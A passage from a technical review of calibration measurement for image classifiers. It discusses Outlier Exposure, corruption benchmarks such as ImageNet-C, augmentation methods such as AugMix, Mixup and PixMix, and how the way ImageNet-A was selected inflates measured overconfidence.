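A higher soft F1 score is better, and the overconfident network in this example scores 0. A score of 1 requires a confidence of 1 in every correct answer and 0 in every wrong one, so the score also measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A perfectly calibrated model that always reports 0.7 scores only 0.3. The score also depends on how many mistakes there are. In the three-level example, adding the out-of-class inputs raises it from 0.31 to 0.40, even though the RMS error gets more than five times worse.

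The code for this measure is worth checking before reuse. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* includes a calibration function that refers to another of Hendrycks's repositories and has a default bin size of 100. Its loop stops one bin early, so it leaves out the most confident answers. This has little effect with 20,000 test inputs, but with 1,000 it drops a tenth of the data, and a constant gap of 0.45 would come out as 0.43.

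### The experiment and its results

The experiment used image networks for SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. According to the appendix, it went as follows:

1. Hold out 5,000 training images (10,000 for Tiny ImageNet) and train a network on the rest.
2. Make a copy of the network and fine-tune it with Outlier Exposure.
3. Fit a separate temperature for each of the two networks on the held-out images, all of which are ordinary.
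4. Test both networks on equal numbers of ordinary and out-of-class inputs, counting every answer to an out-of-class input as wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a correction that they called posterior rescaling. Since a softmax confidence $c$ can't fall below $1/K$, they stretched the range from $1/K$ to 1 over the whole scale from 0 to 1:

$$c'=\frac{c-1/K}{1-1/K}$$

With ten classes, a confidence of 0.1 becomes 0, 0.55 becomes 0.5, and 1 stays 1. Every column in the results below includes temperature scaling, and all values are percentages.

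| Measure | Network | Temperature only | With rescaling | With Outlier Exposure | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMS error | SVHN | 22.3 | 20.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 17.8 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 12.0 | 11.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| MAD error | SVHN | 10.9 | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 11.3 | 11.1 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
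| | Tiny ImageNet | 9.0 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Soft F1 | SVHN | 52.1 | 56.1 | 87.9 | 92.7 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 39.9 | 42.8 | 69.7 | 73.9 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 62.9 | 63.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 |

Outlier Exposure improved all three measures for all four networks. For CIFAR-10, the RMS error fell from 19.4% to 9.3%, and to 6.7% with rescaling. Rescaling mattered mainly for the two networks with ten classes, because with 100 or 200 classes the lowest possible confidence is already close to zero (0.01 or 0.005).

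The SVHN network shows why reporting both kinds of error is useful. Before Outlier Exposure, its RMS error was twice its MAD error, so the gaps must have been very uneven. For example, a gap of 46 percentage points on 24% of the answers and none on the rest would produce both figures.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive a result that helps to explain what rescaling does. Let $r$ be the probability that an input is ordinary, and let $m$ be the probability of its most likely class if it is. They prove that a network that minimises the Outlier Exposure loss perfectly has the confidence

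$$c=r\,m+\frac{1-r}{K}$$

Its answer is right with probability $r\,m$, since an outlier has no right answer. So the confidence is too high by $(1-r)/K$. Rescaling removes this excess completely when the input is certain to be an outlier ($r=0$), but it also lowers the confidence for ambiguous ordinary inputs, where no correction is needed. If an ordinary input has a 70% chance of a right answer, rescaling lowers the confidence to 0.67 with ten classes and to 0.4 with two.

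The published figures are hard to reconcile with an equal mix. Before Outlier Exposure, the CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 5% of ordinary images, so it would be right about 47% of the time on an equal mix. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the MAD error, which would cap it at 60%. A soft F1 score of 39.9% would then require an average confidence of about 55% or less in the correct answers. But a temperature fitted on ordinary images should keep average confidence on them near 95%.

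The figures fit much better with one out-of-class input for every five ordinary ones, the ratio in the paper's detection tests. They would then allow an average confidence of up to 97% in correct answers. Hendrycks and colleagues may have used that ratio here too. If so, the comparison between columns would still be fair, but the errors on an equal mix would probably be much larger than those in the table.

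### How the error depends on the mix

Even if the ratio of ordinary to out-of-class inputs is reported correctly, the calibration error applies only to that ratio. Suppose a network gives every input a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 90% of ordinary inputs. On an equal mix of ordinary and out-of-class inputs, which have no correct label, it is right 45% of the time. Its RMS error is therefore 0.45. Lowering its confidence to 0.45 on every input brings the error on that mix to zero, but the network still can't tell the two kinds of input apart, and its confidence is now far too low for the ordinary ones.

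| Share of out-of-class inputs | Accuracy | Error at confidence 0.9 | Error at confidence 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

The ranking of the two versions reverses between the last two rows. A researcher who tests on an equal mix would choose the version with confidence 0.45, which is the worse choice for a system where one input in ten is out-of-class.

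The soft F1 score doesn't reveal the problem, because lowering the confidence on the equal mix raises it from 0.17 to 0.55. The Brier score also improves, from 0.45 to about 0.25, but a network that gave a confidence of 0.9 to ordinary inputs and 0 to out-of-class ones would do better, at 0.045. That network and the constant one both have a calibration error of zero, so their Brier scores differ only in refinement.

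This objection applies more to the metric than to the Outlier Exposure results. If fine-tuning had simply lowered confidence on everything, the temperature fitted afterwards on ordinary images would have raised it again. The lower false alarm rates are also evidence that the networks had learned to separate the two kinds of input. But this safeguard depends on fitting the temperature on ordinary data. Fitting it on the test mix could lower the calibration error even if the networks had not learned to separate the inputs.

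The training loss also assumes a particular mix of outliers and ordinary inputs. In the analysis by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the network's probabilities are right when the ratio of outliers to ordinary inputs is $\lambda$. A $\lambda$ of 0.5 therefore corresponds to one outlier for every two ordinary inputs, which matches neither the equal mix nor the ratio of one to five. Any of these ratios might suit some application, but the share of unfamiliar inputs in real use is usually unknown and can change.

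### Whether to count out-of-class answers as mistakes

The simplest argument for counting inputs with no correct label is that the definition of calibration requires it, since an answer that can't be correct should have a confidence of 0. A wrong answer also misleads a user who acts on it, whether the network confused two known classes or was never trained on the right one.

An earlier experiment had worked on this basis. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) describes networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on a mix of digits and letters, with every answer to a letter counted as wrong. The paper plots accuracy above each confidence threshold instead of computing a calibration error. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, did much better than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions from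 one network while randomly switching off some of its units. With dropout, accuracy was low even among the most confident answers.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue more generally that confidence should be judged by whether it reveals the classifier's own failures. Detection tests usually measure whether it reveals outliers, but it is often unclear what counts as an outlier. If a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears sees an unfamiliar breed of ape and answers "ape", there is no failure to detect. The usual tests also reward a detector for accepting ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong.

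By this standard, the calibration test of Hendrycks and colleagues is better designed than their detection tests, because it treats all wrong answers alike. Jaeger and colleagues do not fully meet this standard themselves. When they test on new classes, they leave out mistakes on ordinary images so that the result reflects the new classes. They also use a different measure, the error rate among accepted answers averaged over all thresholds. It depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so halving every confidence, for example from 0.9 to 0.45, would not change it. In their comparison of methods, plain softmax confidence performed best overall.

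The main argument against a single confidence value is that it combines two different uncertainties. In the earlier notation, the chance that an answer is correct is $r\,m$, where $r$ is the probability that the input belongs to any known class and $m$ is the probability that the answer is right if it does. A confidence of 0.45 could mean that the input has an even chance of belonging to a known class and would then be easy to classify ($0.5\times0.9$), or that it certainly belongs to one but is hard to classify ($1\times0.45$). Someone who knows only the product can't correct it when the share of out-of-class inputs changes. If that share falls from 50% to 10%, the correct confidence rises to 0.81 in the first case and stays at 0.45 in the second.

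Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that training does little to make a classifier learn about the uncertainty in $r$. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate them, and an airplane may have features that strongly resemble those of one of the two. In their tests of 14 ImageNet models, the usual confidence-based detectors accepted more than 60% of out-of-class images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary ones. Ordinary ImageNet photographs that show several objects also tend to get low confidence, because more than one label fits, and the detectors could barely tell them from images of new classes, scoring about 0.6 where 0.5 is chance.

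### Combining the two kinds of uncertainty

Several later proposals estimate the two uncertainties separately before combining them. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, work out when a classifier should decline to answer. In their model, the best rule is to reject an input $x$ if

$$(1-a-b)\Big(1-\max_y P_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)\Big)+b\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}>a$$

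Here $P_{\text{in}}$ describes ordinary inputs and $P_{\text{out}}$ describes outliers. The expression adds the chance of a wrong label to a measure of how much more typical $x$ is of outliers than of ordinary inputs. The constants $a$ and $b$ reflect how harmful it is to accept an outlier, how many inputs the system may reject, and what share of inputs are ordinary. A user can therefore adjust for a different mix of ordinary inputs and outliers by changing these constants, without retraining the classifier.

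Narasimhan and colleagues also construct a case in which a confidence threshold fails completely. If all $K$ known classes are equally likely for every input, confidence is always $1/K$, whether the chance that the input belongs to an unknown class is 1% or 99%.

Another approach is to give the network an extra class for "none of these". An out-of-class input then has a correct answer, and the lower limit of $1/K$ no longer rules out calibration on such inputs. However, suitable training examples are hard to find. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It classified bottles and cans as "none of these", because they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice. Hendrycks and colleagues had also tried an extra class and found it less effective for detection than their usual method.

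Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, use the most unusual ordinary inputs in place of outliers. They start with a trained classifier and any existing score of how unfamiliar an input is, such as its distance from the nearest known examples. They relabel the 5% of validation inputs with the highest scores as "none of these". They fit a curve that converts the unfamiliarity score into a raw score for this extra class, and apply softmax to all $K+1$ raw scores. The result can express any degree of doubt about whether an input belongs to a known class. The more common method rejects every input above a threshold, which is equivalent to assigning "none of these" a confidence of 1.

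The gains over that alternative were modest. With one unfamiliarity score, ECE fell from 22.6% to 17.3% on iNaturalist, here a set of photographs of plants outside the known classes, and from 40.3% to 37.0% on NINCO, whose new classes look more like the known ones. With another score, ECE rose from 54.5% to 57.4% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic versions of known classes.

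Later work also exposed models to outliers, but in a way that takes less computation. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and added a few unrelated images, photographs of textures, to the data used to fit the temperature or a similar correction. For single models, this was the most effective way to improve calibration when the images changed but the classes stayed the same. But it often made calibration worse on ordinary data, and ensembles did better without it.

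A larger drawback of training with outliers is that it can lower accuracy on images of known classes taken in different conditions. These images still have correct labels, but a network that has learned to be unsure about unfamiliar images may lose the ability to classify them correctly. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with Outlier Exposure, using images from ImageNet classes as outliers, and found that its accuracy on altered images of the known classes was more than 10% lower than after standard training.

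## 2019 to 2021: calibration error on corrupted and altered images

A blurred photograph of a dog still has a correct label. A network can stay calibrated on corrupted images like this by classifying them correctly or by becoming less confident, and the calibration error alone doesn't show which happened. When an image comes from an unknown class, none of the classifier's labels is correct, so it can only respond well by lowering its confidence. Calibration tests on corrupted images became common in 2019, once a standard collection of such images was available.

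### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
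- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each kind of corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 damaged versions of every image, all with the original's label. CIFAR-10-C does the same for the CIFAR-10 test images. The mildest corruptions are hardly noticeable, but the most severe can make an object difficult to recognise, so a calibrated classifier would usually have to be less confident about severely corrupted images.

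Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because a network can learn to handle the kinds it has seen without becoming more robust to others. They supply four extra kinds for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation. Their results cover accuracy and the stability of predictions. They avoided measuring stability with class probabilities, partly because some networks are better calibrated than others.

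### Seven methods under increasing shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, used these corruptions in the first large comparison of how well different methods stay calibrated. They tested seven ways of producing probabilities:

- plain softmax confidence
- temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on ordinary validation data
- ensembles of ten separately trained networks
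- Monte Carlo dropout
- stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a probability distribution for each weight in place of a single value and averages predictions over several draws
- dropout applied only before the last layer
- SVI applied only to the last layer

For image data, Ovadia and colleagues used handwritten digits that they rotated or moved sideways, and CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. They also used newsgroup posts, bacterial gene sequences, and Criteo, a set of 37 million records for predicting whether someone will click an advertisement. To simulate shift in the Criteo data, they replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones.

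They measured accuracy, negative log-likelihood, the Brier score and ECE. They held that inputs outside the known classes have no true label, and for these inputs they mostly examined the models' confidence. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich had instead counted every prediction on such inputs as wrong.

On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy fell and ECE rose as corruptions became more severe. The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE, in percent, across all shifted versions of each dataset.

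| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 5.7 / 12.7 / 28.8 | 5.7 / 10.2 / 16.4 | 4.1 / 9.7 / 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 / 4.9 / 18.0 | 3.1 / 7.2 / 12.9 | 5.5 / 11.3 / 14.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.1 / 3.7 / 11.0 | 2.2 / 3.2 / 5.3 | 4.4 / 10.0 / 14.1 |
| Dropout | 2.1 / 3.4 / 17.4 | 1.7 / 4.3 / 10.9 | 4.3 / 8.5 / 11.6 |
| SVI | 2.9 / 6.4 / 18.7 | not tested | 25.4 / 25.4 / 25.4 |
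| Last-layer dropout | 6.9 / 13.6 / 29.2 | 3.4 / 7.1 / 12.3 | 5.2 / 10.0 / 13.6 |
| Last-layer SVI | 5.8 / 13.5 / 27.5 | 6.5 / 10.6 / 14.8 | 6.6 / 12.7 / 16.2 |

Temperature scaling worked well when the shift was small. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was 2.2% at the lower quartile and 18.0% at the upper quartile, compared with 3.1% and 11.0% for the ensemble. On shifted images, a temperature fitted on clean images was still much better than no correction. On Criteo, however, temperature scaling made both ECE and the Brier score worse.

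Ensembles gave the best results overall. Ovadia and colleagues checked whether this was only because ten networks have more capacity than one. Doubling a network's filters did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium or strong shift, so extra capacity does not seem to be the reason. An ensemble of about five networks gave most of the benefit.

The advantage of ensembles was less clear on Criteo. They had the best median Brier score of the seven methods (0.366, against 0.385 for plain softmax), but their median ECE was slightly worse than plain softmax's. The calibration component of the Brier score also favoured ensembles at most levels of shift, while ECE ranked them near the middle, so two measures of calibration can rank the same predictions differently.

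The ranking of methods also changed with the data. SVI was the least accurate method on ordinary handwritten digits but did best under strong shift. It was hard to get working on ImageNet and failed on Criteo. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that results on handwritten digits are a poor guide to results on the other datasets, and that good calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to shifted data.

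None of the methods solved the problem. In the gene-sequence test, classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria received sequences from those classes mixed with sequences from 60 unfamiliar ones. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried to improve calibration under shift by changing the training images. They measured it with the RMS calibration error, again in bins of 100 predictions. Their method, AugMix, makes altered copies of each training image as follows:

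1. Pick one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colour levels, and apply them in sequence.
2. Do this three times, starting from the original image each time.
3. Average the three results pixel by pixel with random weights.
4. Blend this average with the original image, again with a random weight.

Long sequences of operations can make an image unrecognisable. Averaging the results of several short sequences adds variety while keeping the object visible. Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that resemble the test corruptions, including brightness changes, contrast changes, noise and blur.

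AugMix also penalises a network for giving different predictions for the original image and two altered copies. If $p$, $p'$ and $p''$ are the three vectors of probabilities and $M$ is their average, the loss is

$$-\log p_y+\frac{\lambda}{3}\Big(\text{KL}[p\,\|\,M]+\text{KL}[p'\,\|\,M]+\text{KL}[p''\,\|\,M]\Big)$$

where $y$ is the true class and $\text{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For one network, a Wide ResNet, the altered images alone cut the classification error on CIFAR-10-C from 26.9% to 13.1%, and the penalty reduced it further to 11.2%.

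The comparison included several other ways of changing the training data. Cutout hides part of each image. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another and combines the labels. AutoAugment searches for a good combination of operations, here excluding those that overlap with the test corruptions. Adversarial training uses images altered to mislead the network. The table gives percentages averaged over four network designs.

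| Training | Error, CIFAR-10 | RMS error, CIFAR-10 | Error, CIFAR-10-C | RMS error, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4 | 5.7 | 29.0 | 23.0 |
| Cutout | 4.9 | 4.7 | 30.2 | 22.5 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 13.9 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 4.2 | 30.3 | 19.6 |
| AutoAugment | 5.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 17.4 |
| Adversarial | 17.3 | 11.0 | 27.2 | 11.9 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 3.6 | 12.5 | 8.5 |

The RMS calibration error rose from 5.7% on clean images to 23.0% on corrupted ones with standard training, and from 3.6% to 8.5% with AugMix.

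This improvement could come entirely from better accuracy. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the RMS error. On CIFAR-10-C, the standard networks were right 71.0% of the time, so their average confidence was at most 94%. The AugMix networks were right 87.5% of the time, so theirs was at most 96%. The AugMix networks may therefore have been about as confident as the standard ones and made fewer mistakes, so the improvement doesn't show that they were better at identifying their likely mistakes.

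The ImageNet-C results are better evidence of that. With ensembles and AugMix, RMS calibration error stayed roughly level as the corruptions became more severe, even though classification error rose. Confidence must have fallen along with accuracy.

### Why Mixup did better on corrupted images

Mixup is the only method in the table whose RMS error was lower on corrupted images than on clean ones, and this was true for all four network designs. A likely explanation is that the networks trained with Mixup were underconfident on clean images.

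Mixup trains a network on blended images with labels blended in the same proportions, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. This training rarely rewards a probability near 1 for any class, so the network may also be less confident on ordinary photographs. If so, its confidence on clean images will be too low. On corrupted images, where accuracy falls faster than confidence, the same effect offsets some of the usual overconfidence.

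A simple example shows the effect. Suppose a standard network has an average confidence of 0.98 on clean images and 0.93 on corrupted ones, and its accuracy is 0.95 and 0.72. Now subtract 0.12 from every confidence:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Lowered confidence | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.98 | +0.03 | 0.86 | −0.09 |
| Corrupted | 0.72 | 0.93 | +0.21 | 0.81 | +0.09 |

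The network appears much better calibrated under corruption, but its confidence is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Subtracting slightly more from its confidence would make the gap between confidence and accuracy smaller on corrupted images than on clean ones, as with Mixup.

RMS calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the AugMix table can't directly confirm that the Mixup networks were underconfident. But they were right on 94.8% of clean images, so their average confidence could be at most 5.2 percentage points too high. Overconfidence could produce their RMS error of 13.9% only if it were very uneven, whereas an average confidence of about 81% would easily produce it.

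Other studies support this explanation. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) found that Mixup's blended labels bias confidence downwards and that combining Mixup with ensembles makes the underconfidence worse. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) reported that ordinary networks' confidence clusters near 1 even after temperature scaling, while Mixup networks' confidence is more evenly spread. In the same experiments, blending more than two images at a time led to underconfidence.

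*On Mixup Training* (2019) seems to contradict this, since it found that Mixup improved calibration on clean images, including those of CIFAR-100. The two findings are compatible if Mixup lowers confidence everywhere, because this helps when the original network is very overconfident and does harm when it isn't. Results from Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, fit that pattern (RMS error in percent):

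| Dataset | Standard, clean | Mixup, clean | Standard, corrupted | Mixup, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 22.7 | 12.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 31.2 | 13.0 |
| ImageNet | 5.6 | 5.8 | 12.0 | 7.3 |

On clean images, Mixup helped only on CIFAR-100, where the standard network had by far the largest error.

Underconfidence probably isn't the only explanation. Mixup also lowered the classification error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 23.5%, which alone would reduce overconfidence. The AugMix comparison used less weight decay for Mixup than for the other methods, but this is unlikely to have caused the underconfidence, because Guo and colleagues had found that less weight decay makes networks more overconfident.

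A temperature below 1, fitted on clean images, could correct much of Mixup's underconfidence on those images, but it would also raise confidence on corrupted images and undo some of the apparent gain. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) cites findings that temperature scaling can worsen Mixup's calibration and can change the ranking of methods in general. A low calibration error under corruption is therefore easier to interpret when a paper also reports the error on clean images.

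### PixMix and a different kind of shift

PixMix blends training images with structurally complex pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular units in a neural network. PixMix combines each photograph with these pictures, or with altered copies of the photograph, up to four times by addition or multiplication. Unlike Mixup, it keeps the original photograph's label, so it doesn't train the network to give blended probabilities.

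For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with each method and measured the RMS error on four test sets. ImageNet-C-bar contains artificial corruptions that differ from those in ImageNet-C. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The SIN (Stylized ImageNet) method trains on photographs redrawn in the style of other images. All values are percentages.

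| Training | RMS, clean | RMS, ImageNet-C | RMS, ImageNet-C-bar | RMS, ImageNet-R | Classification error, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.6 | 12.0 | 20.7 | 19.7 | 63.8 |
| Cutout | 3.8 | 11.1 | 17.1 | 14.6 | 64.8 |
| Mixup | 5.8 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 44.6 | 62.3 |
| CutMix | 6.2 | 9.1 | 15.3 | 43.5 | 66.5 |
| AutoAugment | 3.6 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 12.6 | 61.9 |
| AugMix | 4.5 | 9.2 | 15.0 | 13.2 | 61.7 |
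| SIN | 4.2 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 16.2 | 58.5 |
| PixMix | 3.6 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 11.0 | 60.1 |

(The AugMix network here did not use the consistency penalty, which needs at least three times as much memory, so its results may understate what the full method can do.)

PixMix had the lowest RMS calibration error on all three shifted test sets. It roughly halved the standard network's error on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The reduction on ImageNet-C-bar was much larger, from 20.7% to 5.8%, but some of it may have occurred because the training pictures resemble the test corruptions. PixMix cut classification error from 86% to 48% on images overlaid with concentric waves and from 77% to 48% on images with a plasma-like pattern, but only from 38% to 33% on images with sparkles.

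The results for Mixup show most clearly why calibration should be tested on more than one kind of shift. Mixup had the third-lowest RMS error on ImageNet-C, at 7.3%, and the highest on ImageNet-R, at 44.6%. Its classification error on ImageNet-R was slightly lower than that of standard training, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the poor calibration. Only 38% of its predictions were correct, which leaves little room for underconfidence, so the network was probably very overconfident. The lower confidence that seems to help Mixup on corrupted photographs did not carry over to drawings and toys. CutMix, which also combines labels, had almost the same result.

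The eight methods rank in nearly the same order by RMS error on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R is only 0.24. Eight methods are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference suggests that calibration results carry over to similar shifts much better than to different ones.

A network can also have a low RMS calibration error but poor accuracy. In a supplementary comparison, two adversarially trained networks had RMS errors of 10.2% and 10.7% on ImageNet-R, slightly below PixMix's 11.0%. But they misclassified 45.5% and 37.2% of ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 22.6% for PixMix.

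Outlier Exposure was designed to lower confidence on unfamiliar images, but it also improved calibration on corrupted ones. On CIFAR-10-C, it reduced RMS calibration error from 22.7% to 13.0%. Classification error fell only from 26.4% to 25.1%, so nearly all of the calibration improvement must have come from changes in confidence. PixMix reached an RMS calibration error of 3.7% and a classification error of 9.5% on the same images.

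### ImageNet-A: photographs chosen because a model fails

ImageNet-C starts from existing test images and damages them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, instead searched for undamaged photographs that a network gets wrong. The result, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 images from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. Download images from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, using the tags and labels supplied by users.
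2. Run two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each image. Delete the image if any crop is classified correctly, or if either network gives the correct class a probability above 15%.
3. Limit each type of mistake, such as taking a lynx for a Persian cat, to 15 images.
4. Choose clear images by hand that show only one of the classes.

For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 images. The filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated mistakes left 1,452, and they picked 80 of those by hand.

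Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of the images correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% right, a DenseNet-121 got about 2%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, got 28.2%. On ordinary images of the same 200 classes, typical classifiers are right at least 90% of the time.

*Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) reports the RMS calibration error of five networks on ImageNet-A, under the name "ℓ2 calibration error". One network was trained only on ImageNet. The other four were first trained on about a billion Instagram images with noisy labels, then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The RMS error was 54.5% for the ImageNet-only network, 26.8% for an Instagram-pretrained network of the same design, and 17.6% for the largest Instagram-pretrained network.

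### Response-rate accuracy curves

Hendrycks and colleagues also report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a classifier answers only the fraction $r$ of questions on which it is most confident. The response-rate accuracy curve plots its accuracy on those questions against $r$, and the area under the curve (AURRA) is its average accuracy over all response rates.

In the three-level example used earlier, accuracy is 93% on the most confident half of the answers, 84% on the most confident 80%, and 77.5% on all of them. AURRA is one minus the measure that Jaeger and colleagues later used, so it too depends only on how confidence ranks the answers and can't detect overconfidence.

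AURRA depends heavily on overall accuracy. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the curve is flat and the area equals the accuracy $a$. If every right answer ranks above every wrong one, accuracy is 1 up to $r=a$ and $a/r$ after that, so the area is

$$a+\int_a^1\frac{a}{r}\,dr=a\,(1-\ln a)$$

The table compares this maximum, in percent, with Orhan's results on ImageNet-A. The four web-trained networks are in order of size, and the smallest has the same design as the one trained only on ImageNet.

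| Network | Accuracy | RMS error | AURRA | Highest possible AURRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 10.2 | 54.5 | 12.3 | 33.5 |
| Web-trained, smallest | 45.4 | 26.8 | 66.3 | 81.3 |
| Web-trained, second | 53.1 | 22.8 | 75.0 | 86.7 |
| Web-trained, third | 58.1 | 19.0 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
| Web-trained, largest | 61.0 | 17.6 | 82.4 | 91.2 |

For the ImageNet-only network, AURRA was barely above accuracy, so the network's confidence was almost no help in finding its few right answers. For the largest web-trained network, AURRA was about 70% of the way from accuracy to the highest possible value. The web-trained networks were therefore better at ranking their answers by confidence, as well as more accurate.

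### How selecting mistakes raises measured overconfidence

The RMS errors on ImageNet-A are hard to interpret because of how the images were chosen. Even a calibrated classifier is wrong 20% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, and it will look very overconfident on a test set that keeps only those mistakes.

For example, take a perfectly calibrated network that gives 500 answers at 0.95 confidence, 300 at 0.80 and 200 at 0.60. It makes 25, 60 and 80 mistakes at these levels, 165 in total. If we test it again on only those 165 images, its accuracy is zero and its average confidence is 0.73. The RMS calibration error rises from 0 to 0.74, although neither the network nor the images have changed.

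The 15% rule makes this worse. If a network assigns 0.5 to a wrong class and 0.4 to the correct one, its probabilities reflect the uncertainty fairly well. The rule removes that image and keeps images where the correct class received little probability.

The same effect can reach networks that played no part in the selection. Let A be the network that chose the images and B another network that is calibrated on the full pool. By Bayes' rule, the accuracy of B on the selected images at confidence $c$ is

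$$P(\text{B right}\mid c,\ \text{A wrong})=c\cdot\frac{P(\text{A wrong}\mid \text{B right},\,c)}{P(\text{A wrong}\mid c)}$$

If A's and B's mistakes are unrelated at each confidence level, the fraction is 1 and B stays calibrated. If they tend to fail on the same images, the fraction is below 1 and B looks overconfident. For example, if B's confidence is 0.8, A might be wrong on 5% of the images that B gets right and on 80% of those that B gets wrong. Then A is wrong on 20% of the images overall, and B is right on only 20% of those, so B appears overconfident by 60 percentage points.

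Networks trained on the same data share many mistakes, as the low accuracy of other designs on ImageNet-A shows. In Orhan's comparison, training on a billion web images may have improved the networks' calibration in general, but it may also have made their mistakes less like those of a ResNet-50. Either change would lower the RMS error on ImageNet-A, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

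Selection probably does not fully explain the large errors. The photographs come from different sources than ImageNet's, and Hendrycks and colleagues found a large statistical difference between the two sets of images. They also describe recurring failures, such as reliance on colour, texture and background, that would cause mistakes on unselected photographs too. Collecting such failures is a reasonable way to find weaknesses when testing accuracy, but the calibration error measured on them is little guide to how overconfident a network would be on unfiltered photographs.

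A companion set, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 images from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, chosen because a ResNet-50 assigned them to one of those classes with high confidence. In the paper's tests, a ResNet-50's confidence separated these images from ordinary ones no better than chance.

ImageNet-C avoids this problem because it applies the same corruptions to every validation image, whether or not a network classifies it correctly. ImageNetV2 is a closer comparison to ImageNet-A because it also consists of uncorrupted photographs. Recht and colleagues collected this new test set in 2019 and tried to match the way the original ImageNet images were chosen. Orhan notes that accuracy falls by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNetV2, much less than on ImageNet-A.

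## 2019 to 2026: how accurate the estimates of calibration error are

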